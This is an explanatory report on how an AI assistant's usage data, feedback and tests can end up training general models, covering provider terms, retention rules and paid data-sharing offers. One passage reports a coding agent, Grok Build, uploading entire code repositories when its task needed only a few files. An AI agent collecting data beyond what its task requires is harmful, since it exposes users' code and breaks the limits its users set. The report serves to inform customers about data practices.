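# Usage data and evaluations from AI assistants as training material for general models

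## How can an assistant's data become training material for a general model?

A general model is a large AI model that a company trains and releases for many uses. Chatbots run on such models, as do autonomous agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Assistant products (applications that help a person forecast, research, write, code or decide) usually do too. People who use an assistant generate usage data (their questions, the answers, the files they upload and their edits) and feedback. The company behind the assistant typically also writes tests of what good work looks like. A model developer can use any of this material to train a general model, a process called spillover.

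Suppose a small company, the product maker, sells a forecasting assistant. It has no large model of its own, so it rents one from a provider, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains general models and sells access to them. An analyst asks the assistant how likely California is to hold a vote on secession within six months. (Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, an October 2025 talk by the head of a company that makes a research assistant, opens with a similar question.) The assistant adds instructions and some of the day's news articles to the question and sends it all to the provider's API, the interface through which products use the model. The model returns 6% and an explanation. The provider bills the product maker by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word. The analyst thinks 6% is too high, changes it to 3% and clicks a thumbs-down. Six months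 later, it is publicly known whether the vote took place.

The prompt and the answer pass through the provider's machines because the model runs there. The thumbs-down (explicit feedback) and the edit (implicit feedback, because the analyst was not trying to rate the answer) stay with the product maker unless it shares them. The product maker also keeps a file of old questions with known outcomes and uses it to score each new version of the assistant. Running that test also sends the questions through the API, but the product maker does not have to send the outcomes.

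### How a general model is made

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random. Each round of training slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The resulting model can continue a text fluently but does not yet work well as an assistant.

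In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to imitate the responses. Many developers then add preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and shifts the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a second model trained to predict human ratings. For mathematics or code, it is often a fixed rule that checks the answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this variant as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

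Commercial providers publish little about how much data goes into each stage. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, releases everything, so its models are the best source. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train, including about 47 for pretraining and its extensions. The remaining stages were short but had a large effect. A later model in the family scored 8.2% on a 2025 mathematics competition after supervised fine-tuning, 23.3% after preference tuning and 57.9% after RL. Its score on a test of general chat rose with preference tuning but fell by about ten points during RL, so the later stages do not improve every ability.

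Suppose the forecasting company has logged a million conversations of 2,000 tokens each. Those 2 billion tokens would be less than 0.04% of the 5.5 trillion in the main pretraining run of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. But the supervised fine-tuning stage in the Olmo 3 recipe has about 2.1 million examples, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused it, and a million conversations would be nearly half that number. If an assistant's data affects a general model, it probably does so after pretraining.

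### Four routes into training

The most direct way to turn an assistant's data into training material is to put its conversations into the training set. Olmo 3's published recipe does this with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, another organisation's model. WildChat supplies 302,406 of the recipe's fine-tuning examples, about one in seven, and 30,248 of its roughly 150,000 preference pairs. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) collected the conversations by running their own chatbot service and asking users for permission. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that users accepted a notice that the researchers might publish or share their data, and that some sensitive details survived the automatic removal of names and addresses.

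A developer can use the questions people ask an assistant without keeping the assistant's answers. For part of Olmo 3's web-search training, Ettinger and colleagues took questions from existing benchmarks and from users of two public services, one of them the research assistant OpenScholar, who had agreed to the release of their prompts. They kept only questions that required a search and had long, verifiable answers. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 then worked through these questions from scratch, and the team trained Olmo 3 on its roughly 6,600 recorded attempts. This is a small but well-documented case of a research assistant's usage data helping to train a general model. It also suggests that good questions may be scarcer than answers, since a developer with a strong model can generate answers more easily than it can guess what working researchers want to know.

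The evidence on commercial providers comes from public summaries of their training data, which follow the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI answers "no" to training on interactions with the model itself and "yes" to training on interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and the coding assistant Codex. The "no" may mean little, because OpenAI completed the form the day before the model reached the European market. Anthropic answers "yes" to both in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and mentions employees' use of internal versions. Both companies are describing data from users of their own products, subject to those users' settings. Neither company says how much of this data it used or names another company's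 assistant as a source. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an academic review of such summaries, found them generally vague and incomplete.

**Feedback turned into a reward.** A thumbs-down says that an answer was bad, and an edit goes further, because it produces a pair: the model's paragraph as the worse version and the analyst's correction as the better one. A developer can feed such pairs straight into preference tuning. Alternatively it can train a reward model, which assigns each answer a number $r$. In the standard version, training fits these numbers so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

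$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A's number is 1 higher than B's, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. RL then pushes the general model towards answers with high numbers. Anthropic says that it uses preference data in RL, and that chats users report through thumbs and feedback buttons may enter training. Feedback is rarely collected on its own. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* says that when a developer clicks thumbs-down in the API's testing area, in an organisation that has switched on feedback sharing, the form can send the whole conversation up to that point, including uploaded files.

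Preferences can also come from sources other than users. Ettinger and colleagues made many of their preference pairs by pairing a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. How much real user feedback adds beyond such substitutes is an empirical question.

**Tasks and graders.** An RL task consists of a prompt and a grader, as Barber and Denain explain in a study for the research group Epoch AI that draws on interviews with 18 people in the business. The model attempts the task in an RL environment, such as a simulated spreadsheet or a set of documents with a search tool. The same task, grader and environment can also serve as a benchmark, or can produce examples for supervised fine-tuning if the developer keeps the successful attempts.

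The forecasting assistant's work converts easily into this form. The prompt is the analyst's question with the news articles attached, and the grader is the outcome. A common scoring rule takes the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If California holds no vote, the penalty is 0.0009 for a forecast of 3% and 0.0036 for a forecast of 6%. If it does hold one, the penalties are about 0.94 and 0.88. A model learns almost nothing from one question, since a forecast of 0% would usually have scored best, but over thousands of questions the rule rewards a model whose probabilities match how often the events occur.

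Old logs are also useful for testing a model on past events if the assistant saved the articles it retrieved at the time. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on using AI to improve how people find out what is true, points out that such tests are hard to run without giving the answer away, because publishers revise articles after the fact. Saved copies avoid much of this problem because they don't include later revisions.

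A developer can also build tasks like these without seeing any logs. It can hire forecasters, read the product maker's published description of its tests, and write similar ones. Keeping users' data private therefore does not prevent this.

**Findings about use.** A provider may also learn from an assistant's traffic what to train next, without training on the traffic itself. After studies suggested that people mostly ask language models for advice and information, which often needs no long reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues built a version of Olmo 3 that gives short, quick answers. OpenAI says that the API data customers choose to share will help it identify usage patterns and measure model quality, as well as inform training. In the running example, a provider might notice that its model is overconfident about elections and commission new training material on them that contains no sentence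 the analyst typed. This is likely to be the hardest of the four routes to detect, because nothing in the finished model has to resemble the customer's data.

### Stored, trained on narrowly, or trained on generally

Spillover happens when an assistant's data is used to train a general model that everyone uses, including agents. Arguments about spillover often confuse this with the provider storing the data, or with the product maker using it to train a narrow model of its own.

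Storing an assistant's data does not itself improve any model, but it is the practice people most easily mistake for training. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from these models for 30 days, even for customers whose contracts had promised zero data retention (no storage once the model has responded). Anthropic says it will not train new Claude models on this data. A customer may still reasonably dislike the storage, because the data would be available for training if the policy changed or someone broke it.

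Narrow training is common and can look similar from outside. Our forecasting company might fine-tune a small model on its own logs to pick out the news articles that matter. It might also use a provider's fine-tuning service, which produces a customised model for that customer. The provider then has the training examples on its machines, and the terms determine whether it can use them for anything else. At OpenAI, sharing is off by default. If the account owner turns it on, OpenAI can also use the customer's fine-tuning file to inform the training of its general models.

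A company that makes an assistant can also become a model developer. Barber and Denain count Cursor, which makes a popular coding assistant, among the newer model developers that can build training tasks from user data. Whether a model trained on such tasks is narrow or general depends on what else it is good at and who can use it.

### Why it matters

Some people want tools that strengthen human judgement to arrive before powerful autonomous agents. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues for this, since better forecasting and fact-checking could help people see dangers coming and respond sensibly. The market will eventually build many such tools but may be slow with some of them, and when AI is advancing fast, having a tool a few months earlier could mean that a protective capability exists before the danger it is meant for. Elicit's chief executive likewise wants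 the ability to understand and steer the world to grow faster than the ability to accomplish things in it. Both aims assume that one kind of capability can be sped up without speeding up the other equally. That assumption is threatened if a forecasting assistant's questions, corrections and graders are used to train the model that agents also run on, because work on the assistant then improves the agents as well. Agents have to predict the consequences of their actions, so better forecasting is plausibly useful to them.

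How damaging that would be depends partly on how separable the two kinds of skill are. Forethought's 2024 essay gives reasons to think they are separable. Building technology usually offers quick feedback and precise mathematical models, and it divides into specialised parts, whereas understanding the world means combining messy evidence from many fields and correcting for political bias. The essay acknowledges exceptions to each of these contrasts. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) addresses the objection. It predicts that automated negotiation tools will have little effect on the pace of AI in general, but accepts that automating research in one field may have "spillover effects" on others. In such cases, it proposes weighing the benefit of having the tool sooner against the harm of having less time to prepare for advanced AI.

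Others, often the same people, welcome spillover. General models already advise enormous numbers of users, and it would be good if they were better calibrated and flattered less. Elicit's chief executive argues that public tests of these qualities would push the laboratories to improve them. Ought, the nonprofit where Elicit began, expected to learn from building a research assistant how to make machine learning useful for open-ended questions more broadly. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* recommends collecting data and training environments now, including human judgements about what wise decisions look like. People who welcome spillover would want the forecasting company's records to reach the general model, provided the model would learn from them what it appears it would. Forethought is fairly optimistic about this kind of training for forecasting, where events eventually show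 who was right. It worries much more about conceptual research, where training a model on what people find helpful could make it persuasive without making it more accurate.

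## What do the providers' terms allow?

Whether a provider may train on the analyst's question depends mostly on how the analyst accessed the model. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise not to train on traffic from paying businesses unless the customer agrees. All three may train on conversations from their consumer apps unless the user opts out, and Google may also train on what developers send with free API keys.

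### Business contracts, free keys and consumer apps

Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services" under its *Commercial Terms of Service* for businesses, as they stood on 23 November 2026. Customer content means everything the product maker or its users submit and everything the model returns, so the rule covers the analyst's question, the attached news articles and the 6% answer.

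OpenAI's wording is broader. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promises not to use customer content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. That seems to forbid using a customer's logs to decide which new training tasks to commission, even if OpenAI never trains on the logs themselves. Anthropic's training clause doesn't forbid this, but a separate clause makes customer content confidential and limits Anthropic to using it for the purposes of the contract. Lawyers could disagree over whether that clause allows Anthropic to study usage.

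Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google uses prompts and responses from developers on the free quota to develop its products and "machine learning technologies". Human reviewers may read them after Google disconnects them from the developer's account. Google's 2025 *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for Gemini CLI*, which covers a coding tool, states that improving products "includes model training". Once a developer connects an active billing account, Google stops using their prompts and responses to improve its products. The same protection applies to developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, even on the free quota. The terms took effect on 23 March 2026, and ConductAtlas' archive entry *Gemini API Terms of Service* shows the same text still in force in October.

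Paid personal subscriptions fall under the same consumer rules as free accounts. BAA Atlas' *Does ChatGPT train on your data?* (2026) lists Plus and Pro with free ChatGPT as plans whose data is used for training unless the user opts out. Anthropic's *Data usage* likewise groups the paid Pro and Max plans with free Claude. In Google's chat app, training depends on a setting called Keep activity, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). For businesses, OpenAI (2026) promises not to train by default on data from its Business, Enterprise and Edu plans or its API. OpenAI's developer documentation dates the API policy from March 2023.

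| Product | Training by default | Who can change it | How long the provider keeps data | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes | The user | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | BAA Atlas, May 2026 |
| OpenAI API, free or paid | No | An owner of the customer's account | Usually up to 30 days; some features store data until deletion | OpenAI, November 2026 |
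| ChatGPT Enterprise | No | The customer, by explicit agreement | The customer decides | OpenAI, January 2026 |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | Yes | The user | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Anthropic API, any key | No | The customer's administrator | 30 days as standard | Anthropic, May 2026 |
| Claude Code on Team and Enterprise plans | No | The customer | 30 days as standard | Anthropic, May 2026 |
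| Gemini app | Yes, while Keep activity is on | The user | 18 months unless the user changes it; 72 hours with the setting off | Google, October 2026 |
| Gemini API, free quota | Yes, outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | The developer, by activating billing | As Google's general privacy policy provides | Google, March 2026 |
| Gemini API, paid | No | Depends on billing status | "A limited period", for detecting abuse | Google, March 2026 |
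| Google AI Studio with a Workspace enterprise account | No | Depends on account type | "A limited period", for detecting abuse | Google, March 2026 |

Google keeps Gemini chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them earlier.

A product maker can avoid most of these questions by running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own hardware. The prompts then never reach the model's developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral both release such models. If the product maker uses the developer's hosted API instead, it depends on the developer's terms, as it would with OpenAI.

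OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models, though OpenAI allows some exceptions. This affects what the forecasting company can do with its own logs, since half of each log is the provider's output. A small model that ranks news articles probably doesn't compete with Claude, but a general forecasting model trained on Claude's explanations might.

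### Anthropic's change of default

Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default later than its main competitors. Until August 2025, it trained on them only if the user had opted in. The new policy allowed it to train on a conversation unless the user had opted out. Wheeler (2025) described the change in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for the Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms.

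Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the same change as giving users a choice. New users chose during sign-up. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to decide. After that, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic asked everyone but also changed the default, which people often leave alone.

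The change applied to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed. It also covered sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the user signed in with a consumer account. Anthropic extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training. Deleting a conversation keeps it out of future training. The change did not cover business plans or the API, including API access through Amazon's and Google's clouds.

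Anthropic gave two reasons. It wanted better safeguards against scams and abuse, and it expected the data to help future Claude models with "coding, analysis, and reasoning". The second reason is close to a description of spillover, because Anthropic expected conversations with an assistant to improve abilities that its agents also use. Wheeler noted that opt-out defaults had already drawn criticism in the press for weakening users' control.

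### Feedback, safety reviews and previews

ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out Exception* (2026) quotes the Claude consumer terms of 24 March 2026, under which Anthropic will train on material despite an opt-out in two cases: when the user gives feedback on it, for example by rating a conversation, and when it is flagged for safety review. In the second case, Anthropic may use the material to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or advance its safety research.

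ConductAtlas warns that these exceptions could cover "a significant portion" of a user's conversations, but it gives no figure. This is probably an overstatement for most people. A question about Californian secession is unlikely to trigger a safety filter. Questions about engineered pandemics or attacks on power grids are more likely to trigger one, and they are among the questions that matter most to people who want better forecasting tools.

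Under Google's feedback exception, when a user with Keep activity off submits feedback on an answer, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of that person's chats, including uploaded files. Trained staff review the material, and Google may use it to develop machine learning technologies. It can keep the reviewed data for up to three years.

The terms for business customers also make an exception for feedback. OpenAI may "use and exploit Feedback without restriction or compensation", and Anthropic may use feedback without obligation to the customer. How much of the conversation is sent depends on how the user gives feedback. In Claude Code, the feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation history, including code, which Anthropic keeps for five years and may use to improve its products. Claude Code also sometimes shows a short satisfaction survey, which records only the rating.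 If the user then agrees to share the transcript, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months and says it will not train on it.

The forecasting company can avoid this exception by not passing its users' ratings on to the provider.

The terms for preview products change other protections more than they change the training rule. Anthropic offers its beta services "as-is" and caps its liability for them at $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. OpenAI warns that its beta services have not had the same security measures and audits as its finished ones. Neither company's beta clause permits training. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* generally limit customers to evaluation and testing, so a company cannot build a commercial assistant on a preview product unless Google has exempted it. Google exempts several models on its agent platform, including Gemini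 3 Flash.

### Access through a cloud platform

A product maker can rent Claude from a cloud company instead of from Anthropic. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, as they stood on 7 November 2026, Amazon hosts Claude on Bedrock and Google hosts it on Vertex AI. Anthropic ordinarily has no access to the prompts or answers there. This is a stronger protection than a promise not to train on the data, because Anthropic does not hold it. The Development Partner Program, through which organisations can volunteer data for training, is also unavailable on those two services.

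Buying through a cloud company does not always have this effect. Microsoft also sells Claude through its Foundry service, but those requests run on Anthropic's own infrastructure. For some recent models, Anthropic's terms also make an exception to the usual separation on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

### Keeping data without training on it

Under the contracts, permission to store data is separate from permission to train on it. OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API traffic for about 30 days to detect abuse, but promise not to train on it. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, which removes most of that storage.

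In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. Its service terms now let it store and review everything customers send to or receive from models it designates as "Covered Models". This clause "supersedes" any zero-retention commitment. The March 2026 terms had no such clause. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, added on 9 November 2026. Earlier Claude models keep their old arrangements, so customers can still have zero retention if they use a weaker model.

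Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that the company stores conversations because some attacks look harmless until many requests are examined together. An attacker might, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one works. Anthropic says its staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the data is under investigation or the law requires longer storage. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the stored data stays with the cloud company.

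The Covered Models clause overrides promises about retention, but the main contract still forbids training on customer content. A commenter in lebovic's online discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes a further assurance that Anthropic won't use the data "for any non-safety-related purpose". The same commenter objects that 30 days is a minimum, and that for someone using a coding agent "all traffic" amounts to nearly the whole codebase. The objection is reasonable, but it concerns who holds the code, and the ban on training applies however much of it Anthropic holds. Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, but it has agreed that changes will not apply retroactively, which gives some protection to prompts it already holds.

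Anthropic is also building a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. During the rollout, eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention, but only for internal applications. The forecasting company sells its assistant, so it would need a separate agreement with Anthropic to offer its customers zero retention.

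OpenAI took a different approach from Anthropic in August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said the company would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal. Customers supply the storage. The difference from Anthropic is smaller than it first appears, because OpenAI's documentation reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, with written notice. OpenAI can then keep encrypted logs that staff normally do not read. If it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can instead keep flagged content and have people review it.

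Software can collect far more than a customer expects, whatever the contract allows. A security researcher found that Grok Build, a coding agent from SpaceX's AI unit SpaceXAI (called xAI until July 2026, and SpaceXSI in some later sources), was uploading entire code repositories to company storage. This agent is not the Cursor product that later took the same name. In one test described in Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*, the agent sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. SpaceXAI said it never retained code from customers with zero-retention agreements and promised to delete everything uploaded so far. Axios found no clear answer on how long the company had stored the files or whether anyone had opened them. It reported no evidence that the files were used for training, but a whole repository would be much more useful for building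 realistic coding tasks than the few files a user asked about.

### Studying usage without training

Providers also learn from traffic in aggregate. Anthropic does this with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. According to Anthropic's 2024 paper on Clio, a model first summarises each conversation, for example by topic. The software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group, leaving out personal details. The system drops groups with too few people and arranges the rest into a hierarchy for staff to browse. An Anthropic researcher might learn that many people ask for election forecasts and often push back on the answers, without seeing what our analyst wrote. Anthropic first applied the tool to consumer chats and later used it to study API traffic for its reports on AI in the economy.

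This does not change any weights, so a ban on training does not obviously prevent it, although the findings can still guide what the provider trains next. Similarly, Google's consumer settings do not stop it from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services. For paid API traffic, Google applies separate rules to information such as token counts, safety-filter triggers and quality metrics, which it does not count as prompts or responses. This information could show which customers' traffic was growing and how often requests failed, but not that the analyst moved a forecast from 6% to 3%.

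### One question through a free key, a paid key and a chat window

Suppose the forecasting company and the analyst are both in the United States, and the company builds the first version of its assistant on a free Gemini key. When the analyst asks about the secession vote, Google receives the question, the company's instructions, the news articles and the model's answer. Google may use all of this to develop its models, and a reviewer may read it. The analyst has no setting to refuse this, because the company chose the key. To offer the assistant to people in Europe, the company would have to use a paid key under Google's terms.

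The company then connects a billing account. It sends the same text to the same model, but Google no longer uses the text to improve its products and logs it for a limited time to detect abuse. If the forecasting assistant gets its news through Google's search feature, Google stores the prompts and answers for 30 days and can use them to debug that feature. Google also forbids the company to train on those answers and lets it keep their text only for narrow purposes, such as evaluating how the application displays them. The company therefore could not turn the answers into a training set of old questions and evidence, and would have to find its articles elsewhere.

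If the company switched to a paid Anthropic key and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic would by default store the question for at least 30 days and could not train on it. With an older Claude model, an eligible company could still arrange for Anthropic to store nothing.

Suppose the analyst wants a second opinion and pastes the question into a personal Claude account. The forecasting company's contract does not cover this conversation. If the training setting is on, Anthropic may train on the chat and keep it for five years. That includes any correction the analyst types, such as "6% is too high, because the petition has too few signatures", which would have stayed with the company if typed into the assistant. Switching the setting off reduces storage to 30 days and keeps the chat out of training, unless the analyst clicks the thumbs-down or a safety system flags the conversation.

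## What do providers give in exchange for shared traffic?

A business that pays for API access can keep its traffic out of training under the standard terms or agree to share it. OpenAI gives free use of its models to customers who agree. SpaceXAI made a similar offer in 2025, when it was called xAI. Google makes sharing a condition of its free quota, and Anthropic asks some customers to share their coding sessions but does not currently advertise any payment. The sums are small; a company sending OpenAI a million tokens a day would save between $150 and $3,650 a year on the recent models in the offer.

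### OpenAI's free tokens

OpenAI gives eligible organisations in usage tiers 3 to 5 that share their traffic up to 1 million free tokens a day on its larger models and up to 10 million on its smaller ones. Those in tiers 1 and 2, which have generally spent less, get up to 250,000 and 2.5 million. In early September 2026, the larger models included GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller ones included GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. Neither group included a GPT-6 model. Enterprise customers and accounts with zero data retention cannot share their traffic this way.

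The quota resets at midnight UTC. If a request would take the day's total over the limit, OpenAI charges for the whole request, so an organisation that has used 975,000 tokens and sends a request of 30,000 pays for all 30,000. The organisation needs a positive account balance even to use the free tokens. The offer doesn't cover fine-tuned models or tool use. Developers can check which requests were free because the API's response lists OpenAI as the payer, according to a user in the forum thread *Are GPT 5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna enrolled for complimentary daily tokens?*

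The account owner can share all or some of the organisation's projects. OpenAI then receives everything sent to and from those projects, including requests the customer pays for after using up the quota. A company that sends 5 million tokens a day to a larger model therefore shares all 5 million to get 1 million free.

OpenAI launched the offer in December 2024 and planned to end it on 28 February 2025. It first extended the offer to 30 April. In *Good News! Extended*, it then extended the offer indefinitely and promised 30 days' notice before stopping. OpenAI evidently thought the exchange worth continuing, though free tokens also attract developers who may become paying customers. Its interest in the data goes beyond serving the customer who supplies it. On a separate opt-in form that mentions no payment, OpenAI tells customers that sharing helps improve its models' "general capabilities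 and safety".

### What a year of traffic is worth

Suppose the forecasting company's assistant makes 200 calls a day, each of 5,000 tokens. That is exactly 1 million tokens a day, which fits the larger quota, and 365 million a year. Suppose also that each call contains 4,000 tokens of instructions, news and question, and that the model returns 1,000. Providers charge more for output than for input, so the split matters. If $p_{in}$ and $p_{out}$ are the prices per million tokens, the company saves

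$$365 \times (0.8\,p_{in} + 0.2\,p_{out})$$

dollars a year. The table applies the standard rates in OpenAI's *Pricing*, as of September 2026, to five models in the offer.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Saving per day | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 / $30.00 | $10.00 | $3,650 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 / $20.00 | $7.20 | $2,628 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15.00 | $5.00 | $1,825 |
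| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 / $12.00 | $4.00 | $1,460 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.40 | $146 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the company receives 3.6 cents for each forecasting question it shares along with the articles and the answer. If the analyst earns $50 an hour, that pays for less than three seconds of work. A company in one of the lower tiers would get only its first 50 calls free each day, saving $657 a year.

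These figures probably overstate what the company gains. OpenAI guaranteed the promotional rate for GPT-5.6 Sol only until 21 November 2026, and there are cheaper ways to buy similar work. The newer GPT-6 Sol costs $2 for input and $10 for output, according to OpenAI, so the same traffic would cost $1,314 a year without sharing. OpenAI also halves its prices for work sent in batches, which suits a company that can wait for results. It charges a tenth of the normal input price for text cached from an earlier request, such as instructions that don't change.

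A company with more traffic could gain considerably more from the smaller models, whose quota is ten times as large. Using all 10 million tokens on GPT-5.6 Terra every day would save $14,600 a year. That could matter to a company with two or three employees but would hardly influence a bank or a large consultancy.

### Shared tests and fine-tuning data

Providers give customers free tokens in exchange for logs. OpenAI has also offered customers something in return for their tests and training tasks, which can be more useful to a developer than logs because they include a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

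Customers who shared their evaluations could run up to seven a week for free on OpenAI's Evals platform. If the forecasting company has a test of 500 old questions, each the same size as one of its ordinary calls, one run with GPT-5.6 Sol would normally cost $18. Seven free runs would save $126 a week, more than twice what the free tokens save. In return, OpenAI would receive the questions and whatever the company had uploaded to grade the answers, so the test would no longer be private.

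OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would close the platform used for this offer, according to its *Deprecations* page. It made existing evaluations read-only on 31 October and scheduled the dashboard and API to shut down on 30 November. It recommends Promptfoo, a separate testing tool. A company that now runs its test through the ordinary API can keep the results on its own machines, but it still shares the test questions if data sharing is on for that project.

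The other offer is for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which OpenAI customises a model using the customer's own tasks and grader. Customers who share this data pay half price to use the finished model. For a customised o4-mini, an older small model, the price falls from $4 to $2 per million input tokens and from $16 to $8 per million output tokens. Training costs $100 an hour either way.

At the same 200 calls a day, the discount would save the company $1,168 a year. But the customised model would still cost nearly twice as much to run as the ordinary o4-mini, so sharing tasks to get the discount makes sense only for companies that already want a customised model.

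OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users and will stop existing users from creating new jobs starting 6 January 2027. The closure applies to customers whether or not they share traffic, so it is weak evidence of how much OpenAI valued the shared material.

### xAI's credits and Google's free quota

xAI offered a flat monthly sum. A copy of its documentation from April 2025, in Apidog's *Free Credits*, describes $150 a month in API credits for teams that agreed to share their requests. A team had to have spent at least $5 first, and only its administrator could enrol it. Once enrolled, it could not opt out. The offer excluded the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom.

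The credits were worth $1,800 a year, about as much as OpenAI's free tokens in the calculation above. The ban on leaving made the exchange considerably worse for a growing company, since a team might enrol while testing an idea and later acquire real customers. A company could have both sharing and non-sharing teams, so it could move its customers' traffic to a team that had never enrolled, but the requests it had already shared would stay shared.

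The offer has probably ended, though the evidence is indirect. Yangmao AI's *Grok API free credits*, a third-party guide updated in June 2026, advises developers to treat it as over unless it appears in their own account, and suggests May 2025 as the end date. By July 2026, X, the social network under the same ownership, was returning up to 20% of what developers spent on its own API as free xAI credits, with no mention of sharing data. xAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* from 2025 promised not to train on customers' data "without notice", which is weaker than a promise to ask permission.

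Google's free quota is a similar exchange, except that developers outside Europe must share data to get it. The quota does not require a billing account. Google limits requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day. It shows each developer the current limits in an online dashboard but does not guarantee them. In *Reduced Rate Limits*, Scarlet complained that Google had cut free AI Studio users to ten, twenty or thirty requests. A reply, apparently from Google's staff, said the company sometimes adjusts limits to demand. An assistant that needs 200 calls every day cannot safely depend on such a quota.

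Developers in Europe get free access without sharing their traffic, so Google must have other reasons for offering the quota, most likely to win developers who will pay later. This makes it hard to put a price on the data alone, and the same is true of OpenAI's free tokens.

### Anthropic's Development Partner Program

Anthropic's programme is narrower. According to its *About the Development Partner Program*, organisations can volunteer their Claude Code sessions for training and other improvements. Anthropic keeps the sessions for up to two years, even if the organisation later leaves. It does not collect conversations from the Claude apps or API calls unrelated to Claude Code. On this description, the forecasting company could join without sharing any of its analysts' questions.

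It would still share something about forecasting. If one of its engineers used Claude Code to repair the assistant's test suite, the session could contain the old questions, their outcomes and the code that scores them. One such session might be more useful to a developer building training tasks than many days of ordinary traffic.

The contract is broader than the help page. Once a customer has joined, the service terms let Anthropic use "the data that Customer submits to the Services" for its products, including to train models, and they do not limit this to Claude Code. Anthropic appears to collect only coding sessions now, but the same clause would let it collect forecasting traffic from those customers. A company relying on the help page's narrower description should ask Anthropic to confirm it in writing.

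In mid-2025, Anthropic told members of the programme that they could claim a 30% discount, including $1.125 off per million tokens written to the cache and 9 cents off per million read from it. Anthropic ended the discount on 31 July 2025, or earlier for any organisation that left, and no longer advertises a payment. Within a month of the discount's end, it announced its change of default for consumer accounts, which gave it a much larger source of coding data for which it pays nothing extra. Whether the two decisions were connected is unknown.

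### Who accepts, and what the providers receive

Small developers and hobbyists have the most to gain from these offers. In the forum thread *I don't see complimentary daily tokens*, an enrolled user describes a budget of $5 and total use of about 491,000 tokens. Another, in *I enabled data sharing, but the free tokens were not granted*, was in the lowest paid tier and had one project. The blog post *Unlock FREE Daily GPT-5 Tokens* recommends the offer to people building personal projects. Academic researchers who work with public data are also likely to accept, since they have little to keep private and their budgets are often small. These are only scattered examples, and a few larger customers could supply most of the data.

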